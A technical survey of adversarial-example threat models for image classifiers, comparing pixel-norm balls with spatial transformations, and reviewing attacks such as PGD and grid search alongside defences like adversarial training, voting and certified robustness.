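# Spatial transformations, Wasserstein distance and adversarial patches as threat models for image classifiers

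## Adversarial examples, norm balls and what they leave out

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that an image classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "bus". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. On handwritten digits, these changes left no labels right, while random noise roughly sixteen times as large, which made the digits barely readable, still left about half right.

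Most later work allows only changes that are small in a pixel norm, a measure that compares two images pixel by pixel. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but by that measure it can be further from the original than a blank grey rectangle. Spatial transformations, the Wasserstein distance and adversarial patches are three attempts to describe changes that pixel norms handle badly.

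### The classifier and its attacker

A grey-scale image with n pixels is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), each between 0 for black and 1 for white; a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. The network computes a score for each class from this list and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the network's error on image x with correct label y, where θ stands for the network's weights. It is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

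A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about the attacker, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sorts into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. A white-box attack has full access to the model, including its weights, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or a substitute model that the attacker has trained. Substitutes work because images altered to fool one network often fool another with a different design or different training data, as Szegedy and colleagues had already found.

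The perturbation set S(x) defines the attacker's capabilities. It contains every altered version of image x that the attacker may produce. The set must be limited because an attacker free to make any change could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, and "bus" would then be the correct label.

### Norm balls

The usual perturbation set is a norm ball. Write d = x′ − x for the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the three measures in common use:

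- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ (strictly speaking not a norm, though the name has stuck).
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(d₁² + … + dₙ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, max |dᵢ|.

The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of images whose difference from x has a norm of at most ε. An attacker limited to the ℓ∞ ball can change every pixel, but none by more than ε.

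*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified the ℓ∞ limit by the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to differences below that precision, but it may do so. Thousands of tiny changes, each chosen using the network's weights to push the output in the same direction, can add up to a large change in the output. The limit now standard on small photographs is 8/255, eight times the precision of the file, so the original argument does not justify it. It rests instead on the judgement that changing each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range does not alter what the picture shows.

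A six-pixel example shows where such judgements go wrong. The row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) is a white bar on a black background. We can shift it right by one pixel and fill the gap with black, or paint the whole row a uniform grey.

| Altered row | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted: (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Grey: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 1.22 | 0.5 |

The shift changes two pixels by the full range, so its ℓ2 distance is √2, or 1.41. The grey paint changes six pixels by half the range, so its ℓ2 distance is √(6 × 0.25), or 1.22. Any ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball big enough to hold the shifted bar therefore also holds the grey row, which has no bar left to recognise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) similarly note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey and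 fool any classifier. The ℓ0 count correctly ranks the shift as the smaller change, but only because the bar is wide and plain. Shifting the stripes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) by one pixel changes all six values.

### Searching the ball, and training against the search

Nobody can check every image in a ball. Even a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers to vary. Attackers search instead, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations:

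x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then returns the result to the nearest point of the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel. If a pixel started at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and four steps of 0.01 have brought it to 0.54, the projection sets it back to 0.53. For the ℓ2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole difference d to length ε. The projection also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Attackers usually start from a random point in the ball and often run the search several times. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is older and weaker, takes a single step of full size ε.

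Adversarial training turns the search into a defence. At each training step the defender runs an attack on the current network and trains on the altered images it produces. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. S(x) does not have to be a norm ball, and Mądry and colleagues named richer notions of visual similarity as a direction for future work. The method does need a reasonably good way to solve the inner problem. For the ℓ∞ ball, they had evidence that PGD was one, since runs from 100,000 random starting points around an image ended at many different places but with nearly the same loss.

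On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Results have improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models published between 2018 and 2024 that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for this setting. The most robust of them scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks.

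### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

The scores of that early network fell from 56.1 to 50.0 to 45.8 because the attacks improved, while the model stayed the same. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images still classified correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger search may find adversarial examples that the last one missed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show an image of a handwritten eight on which PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found nothing that fooled the network. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network labelled "two". Carlini and colleagues report that most proposed defences soon fail against attacks designed specifically for them.

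Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the same quantity. It is the share of test images for which there is a proof that every member of the perturbation set gets the correct label. A proof method may fail on an image that is safe, so the certified figure can be too low but, if the proofs are sound, never too high. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends heavily on training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first, trained adversarially, had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier could prove nothing about any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and they put its certified accuracy at about zero. The second, trained to be easier to verify, had 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified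 accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was only 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first network.

The second network's proofs rely largely on interval bound propagation, which pushes a whole box of images through the network at once. At the input, each pixel has an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, written as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. An activation function that never decreases, such as the common ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), is applied to the two ends of each interval separately. If at the last layer the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no image in the box can change the label.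 Gowal and colleagues note that this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The method's weakness is that it ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute x₁ + x₂ and each has the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −0.4 and 0.4. This looseness accumulates over many layers, and for an ordinary network the final bounds are usually too loose to be useful. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by including the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns to make them tight.

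Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build from it a smoothed classifier g: add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times over, let f label each noisy copy, and return the most frequent label. If the top label comes up with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

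R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The intuition is that a small deliberate change shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote cannot swing far. Since nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly, the defender estimates them by sampling, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2. Progress at the larger radius has been modest: *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the class probabilities are all one knows about f, Gaussian noise certifies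 an ℓ2 ball and nothing beyond it. Other perturbation sets call for another kind of randomness.

### Why the ball is too narrow

Those radii are tiny compared with the ℓ2 distance a one-pixel shift can produce. In a grey-scale image 224 pixels high with a single vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes one pixel in each row by the full range. The resulting ℓ2 distance is √224, or about 15, so a proof at radius 0.5, or even 2, does not cover the shifted image.

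Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, put the general argument compactly. It has three premises.

1. An adversarial example should look like the original. Nobody has a rigorous definition of "looks like", which would have to capture human perception, so researchers adopted closeness in a norm as a stand-in.
2. If two images are close enough in a norm, they do look alike.
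3. Two images can look alike without being close in a norm. A slight rotation or shift is the standard case.

It follows that a norm ball of the usual size leaves out altered images that a person would label without hesitation.

Few people dispute that the norm is only a stand-in for human similarity. Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks helped make the three norms standard, wrote that no distance metric matches it perfectly, and *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which neither pixel norms nor the Wasserstein distance fitted what people perceive. The claim that close images look alike depends on what counts as "close enough", and the grey row shows what happens when ε is too large. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that even a change with a small norm can matter a great deal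 if it removes an important edge. That objection applies to particular values of ε and can be met by choosing a smaller one. But no choice of ε repairs the third premise, because any ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the shifted bar also includes the grey row.

The argument shows that the norm ball omits harmless-looking images, but only experiments can show whether classifiers fail on them. It also does not make norm balls useless. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-limited threat model is highly limited, but they defend it as a well-defined exercise and argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is plausible when the realistic attacker can also make those small changes, but it does not automatically hold for every alternative threat model. For example, a classifier might resist every rotation of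 an image and still fail against PGD, because the rotations include hardly any of the pixel-level noise in an ℓ∞ ball.

A separate criticism concerns the attacker's motives. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. Borji asks why changes to a traffic sign should have to be imperceptible when nobody may be watching the camera feed, and would count any altered image as adversarial if its true label is unchanged and the classifier gets it wrong. Three requirements are easy to confuse. A change can be imperceptible, meaning that a person cannot see it; label-preserving, meaning that a person would still give the image the same label, even if the change is plainly visible; or inconspicuous, meaning that a person sees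 it without finding it suspicious, like a sticker on a lamp post. Norm balls are meant to capture the first requirement, and wider perturbation sets often capture only one of the others.

Spatial transformations move the content of an image. They can rotate, shift or rescale the whole image, or apply a flow field, which gives each pixel a displacement vector showing where in the original image its value comes from. The Wasserstein ball treats brightness as mass that the attacker can move between pixels, and limits the total amount moved, weighted by distance. By this measure, the shifted bar is closer to the original than the grey row is. An adversarial patch is a small region whose pixels the attacker can set to any values. In *CertMask* (2025), it is a square covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image. This threat model limits the area of the change but doesn't require the change to be inconspicuous.

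## Attacks that rotate, shift and rescale the whole image

The simplest spatial attack rotates, shifts and rescales the whole image, using an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu, a vertical shift δv and a scale factor s. The perturbation set S(x) contains every image the attacker can make from x with each of these parameters within a stated range. S(x) has only four dimensions, whereas a norm ball has thousands, but most images in S(x) lie far outside any commonly used norm ball.

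### From four numbers to a new image

Positions are measured from the centre of the image. The transformation moves the content at (u, v) to (u′, v′):

```
⎡ u′ ⎤       ⎡ cos θ   −sin θ ⎤ ⎡ u ⎤   ⎡ δu ⎤
⎣ v′ ⎦ = s · ⎣ sin θ    cos θ ⎦ ⎣ v ⎦ + ⎣ δv ⎦
```

Rotating an image by an angle θ about its centre moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r · sin(θ/2). The corner of a 32-by-32 image is 16√2, or 22.6, pixels from the centre, so a 30° rotation moves it 11.7 pixels. The same rotation moves content two pixels from the centre by about one pixel. Enlarging the image by 10% moves the corner 2.3 pixels.

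The new positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid. Software therefore works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the point in the original that the content came from, and estimates the brightness there from the four surrounding pixels. The usual method is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left pixels to the right ones, and a fraction b of the way from the top pixels to the bottom ones, its brightness is

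(1−a)(1−b) · top left + a(1−b) · top right + (1−a)b · bottom left + ab · bottom right

With a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, the two left pixels each get a weight of 0.375 and the two right pixels each get 0.125. The interpolated value changes continuously with the angle, shift and scale, so an attacker can compute how the classifier's loss changes with each. Interpolation also blurs the image slightly. In an extreme case, shifting the stripes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) by half a pixel turns the whole row grey, although photographs seldom have such fine detail.

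Rotating or shifting an image also leaves gaps at its borders, which researchers fill in different ways. Engstrom and colleagues mostly used black. Others mirror the image at its edge. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tile copies of the image into a mosaic, move the mosaic and cut out the middle. A cyclic shift takes the columns pushed off one side and puts them back on the other. A crop shift moves the cropping window within a larger photograph, so real scenery enters the frame, as when a camera turns slightly. Each choice gives a different perturbation set, so accuracy figures from different choices are not strictly comparable.

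### Three searches of the same set

Engstrom and colleagues left out scaling. Their attacker could rotate an image by up to 30° either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. The shift limit was 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. A 30° tilt is easy to see, so these changes are meant to preserve the label, not to be imperceptible.

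They compared three ways of searching for a transformation that fools the classifier:

- The gradient attack is PGD applied to the angle and the two shifts instead of the pixels. It starts from a random point and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range. It needs white-box access.
- The worst-of-10 attack draws ten transformations at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst.
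- Grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 775 transformations. Like worst-of-10, it needs only the classifier's outputs.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks with standard training. The second row gives their accuracy after a single random transformation, with no search.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
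| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient attack | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy no more than one random transformation did. Trying ten random transformations lowered it far more, without any access to the network's internals. Random draws work well because many images are vulnerable to a large share of transformations. Engstrom and colleagues found that the classifier failed on most images at only a small share of the grid points, but on a substantial minority at 20% or more. If a fifth of all transformations of an image fool the classifier, ten random draws will find one 89% of the time. If only one in a hundred does, ten draws will usually miss, and the attacker needs a systematic search.

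Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a grid search attack was 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both.

The transformations can push part of the object out of the frame, but this cannot be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with enough black that nothing could leave the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. The black corners of a rotated image do not explain the drop either, since a standard CIFAR-10 network scored only 5.4% when mirrored content filled the gaps.

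### Why following the gradient fails

PGD works well in a norm ball because, as Mądry and colleagues found, runs from different starting points reach nearly the same loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and sideways shift, and found a rugged surface with many low peaks. A search that only goes uphill stops at a nearby peak, which is often too low to change the label. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the search no direction. The attack did not run out of steps, since 200 steps of 1% are enough to cross the whole range twice.

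Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few dimensions. This is plausible, since a search with 3,072 pixel values to vary can usually go up in another direction when one is blocked, while a search with three parameters has few other directions to try. Bilinear interpolation probably adds to the problem. The gradient depends only on differences between neighbouring pixels, so it contains little information about the effect of turning the image another 10°. The angles that fooled the ImageNet network often formed several separate bands, and the network classified the image correctly at angles between them.

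The same small number of dimensions makes grid search practical, because the attacker has to run the network only 775 times per image. A grid with just two brightness values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would have 2³⁰⁷² points, a number with 925 digits. Each added parameter multiplies the number of runs, so testing five scale factors would raise it from 775 to 3,875. The grid also skips the transformations between its points, with angles 2° apart and ImageNet shifts 12 pixels apart, so even the grid results are only upper bounds on true robustness.

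Theau and Ducoffe (2026) found the same weakness of gradients in a different task. Their paper, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tests a system that works out an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. They rotated 100 images by up to 30° and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, did no better than random search, and it did worse once the attacker could also change the contrast. GeoRobust was the most damaging attack at every range. It divides the parameter ranges into boxes and keeps splitting those that could still contain the worst case. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, the median error levelled off at about 500 metres under APGD but passed 1,000 metres under GeoRobust within two seconds per image.

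### Adding scale

Two other studies include scaling, but they measure the smallest transformation that changes the label. This requires a common measure of size for rotations, shifts and enlargements, since degrees and pixels cannot sensibly be added. The ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images does not work either, because a white shape on black is equally far from every copy that does not overlap it, whether the copy has moved slightly or turned upside down.

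*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures the size of a transformation by applying it gradually and adding up the small ℓ2 changes to the image along the shortest path. It divides this total by the ℓ2 norm of the original image, so a score of 1.5 means that the accumulated change is 1.5 times that norm. The method searches a grid of transformations in order of increasing distance from the unaltered image and stops at the first one that changes the label. In the experiments, it always found one.

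On MNIST, a small neural network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average score of 1.5 when the attacker could combine shifts, rotations and scaling. A linear classifier scored 0.6. For one image of a four, a slight change of size fooled the linear classifier, while the neural network tolerated large changes of size but was less tolerant of rotation. Scores on CIFAR-10 were generally much lower. For CIFAR-10 images with average or below-average scores, Fawzi and Frossard judged the smallest fooling transformation hardly perceptible. In that respect, the finding is stronger than the 2.8% under grid search, which includes plainly visible tilts. However, their network was weak even by the standards of the time and mislabelled 22.7% of unaltered test images.

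The cost of the Manitest search rises exponentially with the number of parameters. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, proposed a faster gradient method called ManiFool. At each step it computes how the pixels should change to bring a rival class closer, and keeps only the part of that change that a shift, rotation or rescaling can produce. It then applies the corresponding transformation and repeats the process until the label changes. It does this for several rival classes and returns the smallest result. Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST images:

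| Allowed changes | Manitest score | ManiFool score | Manitest time | ManiFool time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.54 | 1.68 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Shift and rotation | 1.33 | 1.40 | 23.9 s | 3.6 s |
| Shift and scaling | 1.32 | 1.41 | 34.6 s | 6.2 s |
| Shift, rotation and scaling | 1.25 | 1.26 | 29.5 s | 3.1 s |

A lower score means a smaller change was enough. Adding scaling to shifts helped the attacker about as much as adding rotation did (scores of 1.32 and 1.33), so omitting scaling, as Engstrom and colleagues did, makes the attacker noticeably weaker.

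The table also seems to contradict the finding that gradients fail, because ManiFool came within 10% of the grid-based result every time. This may be partly because ManiFool has no fixed limit and keeps going until the label changes, with momentum helping it past low peaks. MNIST is also the only one of the three datasets on which the gradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues clearly beat a single random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues objected that nobody knew how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum. That objection still applies to ImageNet, where Kanbak and colleagues considered Manitest too slow to check it. Even so, every transformation that ManiFool finds does make the classifier fail. One that Kanbak and colleagues describe as imperceptible made an ImageNet network label a horse as a basset hound.

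### One pixel, without a search

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested networks without an attacker. They applied a fixed one-pixel change to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the network's top label changed. In one test, they moved the cropping window by a pixel. In two others, they shrank the picture, placed it on a larger canvas and moved it by a pixel. In the last, they left the picture in place and enlarged it by a pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

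With the cropping window, the label changed for 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. With pictures placed on a canvas, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the label about 10% of the time when the picture was close to the size the network expected. When the picture was only about 100 pixels across, the rate rose to about 30% in the more modern networks.

These results are surprising because the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position, which ought to make position irrelevant. Azulay and Weiss trace the failure to subsampling. To reduce computation, most such networks keep only every second value after certain layers. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre. If the network keeps the even positions, it detects an eye at position 10 but misses the same eye at position 11. The effect builds up over many layers.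 In one network they tested, the overall subsampling factor was about 60, so only about one shift in 3,600 (60 × 60) should leave the result exactly unchanged.

Training on randomly cropped pictures does not fully make up for this. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in pictures framed that way. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of an image that closely resembled training images, but did so up to about 30% of the time for unusual images.

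### Newer models

Larger models trained on more data change their predictions less often under these attacks, but they can still be fooled. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested crop shifts on 1,000 ImageNet images. The figures below give the share of images whose predicted label an attacker could change by choosing the worst shift.

| Model | 1 pixel | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
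| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 15.8% |

ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and ConvNeXt-L is a larger and more recent one. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large image collections. OpenCLIP's poor result suggests that scale alone does not solve the problem. However, Shifman and Weiss classified its outputs by comparing them with those of similar images instead of training a final layer, which may account for some of the gap. A random nine-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label only 4% of the time, so the attack's success again came mostly from choosing the shift.

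In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured accuracy under the worst cyclic shift for two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into square tiles and relate the tiles to each other. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller one and from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger one. In the tests of Engstrom and colleagues, shifts alone had reduced a standard ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.0% to 60.4%. The two studies used different shift ranges and treated image borders differently, but vision transformers are clearly still vulnerable to shifts.

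Many current systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in words. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked two of these models multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 560 images, then altered the images and asked again. For each type of alteration, the table gives the share of images for which at least one alteration of that type changed the answer.

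| Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 19% | 17% |
| Rotation by 30° left or right | 15% | 16% |
| Scaling to 0.9 of the original size | 8% | 6% |

Some of these changes are legitimate, because a few questions concern orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. But Rosenfeld and colleagues tried only two rotations and one scale factor, and never combined them, so a real search would probably find more failures. The GPT-4o version tested dates from May 2024, and newer models may do better.

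*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) shows that some open models are still vulnerable to spatial changes. It tested models from four families, including Qwen and Gemma, on images with 49 types of alteration. Mild spatial distortions often hurt performance more than severe changes to brightness or colour. The largest losses, up to 34 percentage points, came from resampling the image and bending it elastically.

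Performance also depends on what the image shows. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Unlike classification, this task requires the model to recognise the rotation itself. For pairs where the answer was yes and the rotation was a quarter, half or three-quarter turn, GPT-5.2 was right on 99% of photographs but only 85% of sketches. With printed letters turned by 10° to 90°, it was right 53% of the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar objects and do much worse when they have only shape to use.

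## Training for and proving robustness to geometric transformations

Training can recover most of the accuracy lost to rotations and shifts on small images, and part of it on full-size photographs. Proving robustness is harder, because rotating or rescaling a digital image also changes its pixel values slightly, in ways that depend on the angle and the picture.

### Augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

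Engstrom and colleagues tested three defences that leave the network's design alone.

The simplest defense is random augmentation, which applies one random rotation and shift to each image at each training step. On CIFAR-10, these came either from the attacker's range (30° and 3 pixels) or from a wider one (40° and 4 pixels). This prepares the network for typical transformations rather than the worst-case ones an attacker looks for.

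Adversarial training would prepare a classifier for the worst transformation of each image, but gradient search is too weak to find that transformation reliably, and searching a full grid would make training hundreds of times slower. Engstrom and colleagues compromised with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transformations of each image, runs the network on all ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. Each step takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

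Voting happens at test time and needs no retraining. The defender makes several copies of the incoming image, each with a random rotation of up to 15° and a random shift of up to 5% of the image size, and returns the label the classifier predicts most often. Random transformations do much less harm than chosen ones, so applying one will often move an image away from the angle the attacker picked. Inference time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

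The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images and under the 775-point grid search.

| | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 91.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 50.2 |
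| Worst-of-10, voting | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range, voting | 93.4 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 56.2 |

On CIFAR-10, plain augmentation accounts for most of the gain. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten. The augmented ImageNet network was more accurate on randomly transformed pictures (68.6%) than on upright ones, as if upright pictures had become the unusual case. Worst-of-10 training added 20 points under attack without this side effect.

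How well voting works depends on how the network was trained. With a standard CIFAR-10 network, voting raised accuracy under attack only to 7.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%, because the network misclassified too many of the rotated copies. Training on the wider range also matters more with voting. If the attacker rotates an image by 30° and the defender rotates a copy by another 15°, the network receives an image rotated by 45°. On CIFAR-10, voting added about ten percentage points to the accuracy of the network trained on the wider range and about eight to that of the network trained on the narrower range.

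Networks also learn how the gaps left by a transformation are filled. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random transformations with black borders, and its accuracy was 59.9% under a grid search that also used black borders. When the search filled the gaps with mirrored image content instead, accuracy fell to 40.6%. A network trained with a random choice between the two fills reached 57.0% with black borders and 52.6% with mirrored ones. Training with one kind of border therefore defends against a narrower set of perturbations than "rotations of up to 30°" suggests.

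Kanbak and colleagues fine-tuned networks on transformations found by their gradient method, which Engstrom and colleagues judged less effective than worst-of-10 training. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, identify the image regions that a network relies on, then fine-tune it to rely on the same regions after a flip or rotation. This raised average accuracy on transformed ImageNet pictures by 0.55 percentage points for one network and 0.33 for another. These figures are averages over transformations, and the results above show that worst-case accuracy can be much lower.

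### Building the invariance into the network

An alternative is to design a network whose output cannot change when the image shifts. A layer is equivariant to shifts if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, and invariant if its output does not change. Convolution with a small filter is equivariant, but the subsampling that Azulay and Weiss blamed for failures under one-pixel shifts is not.

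Max pooling, a common form of subsampling, keeps the larger value of each pair, so it turns the repeating row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1). If the row is shifted by one pixel, to (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the output is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has no stripes.

Anti-aliased pooling, which Zhang proposed in 2019, takes the maximum at every position, blurs the results by averaging each with its neighbours using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and only then drops every second value. The original row now gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and the shifted row gives (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). The largest difference between the two outputs falls from 1 to 0.25, so the layer is less sensitive to the shift but still not invariant. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues object that such methods often require retraining or substantial redesign.

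They preferred global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image and so discards its position. They added it to VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and tested it on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. Shifting a centred image lowered the original network's accuracy by nine percentage points on average. The most stable modified version lost five points and had almost the same overall accuracy as the original. Subsampling explains part of the remaining loss. In a small experiment on MNIST, accuracy rose and fell regularly as the digit moved, recovering whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size.

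The same change did not help with rotation or scaling. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated images by up to 20°, the original network's accuracy was among the most stable. The version most robust to shifts had the lowest accuracy, though it also started slightly lower. Under scaling, all versions lost accuracy similarly. Averaging over positions discards where a feature is, but a filter that responds to upright edges still responds differently to tilted ones wherever they are.

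To handle rotation, a designer can give each layer copies of each filter rotated to several angles, and pool over the angles as well as the positions. Quarter turns then leave the pooled output exactly unchanged, because they move every pixel onto another pixel. A 10° turn requires interpolation, so the output is only approximately unchanged. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) lists the practical drawbacks as computation, memory and the difficulty of designing such layers for more complicated combinations of transformations.

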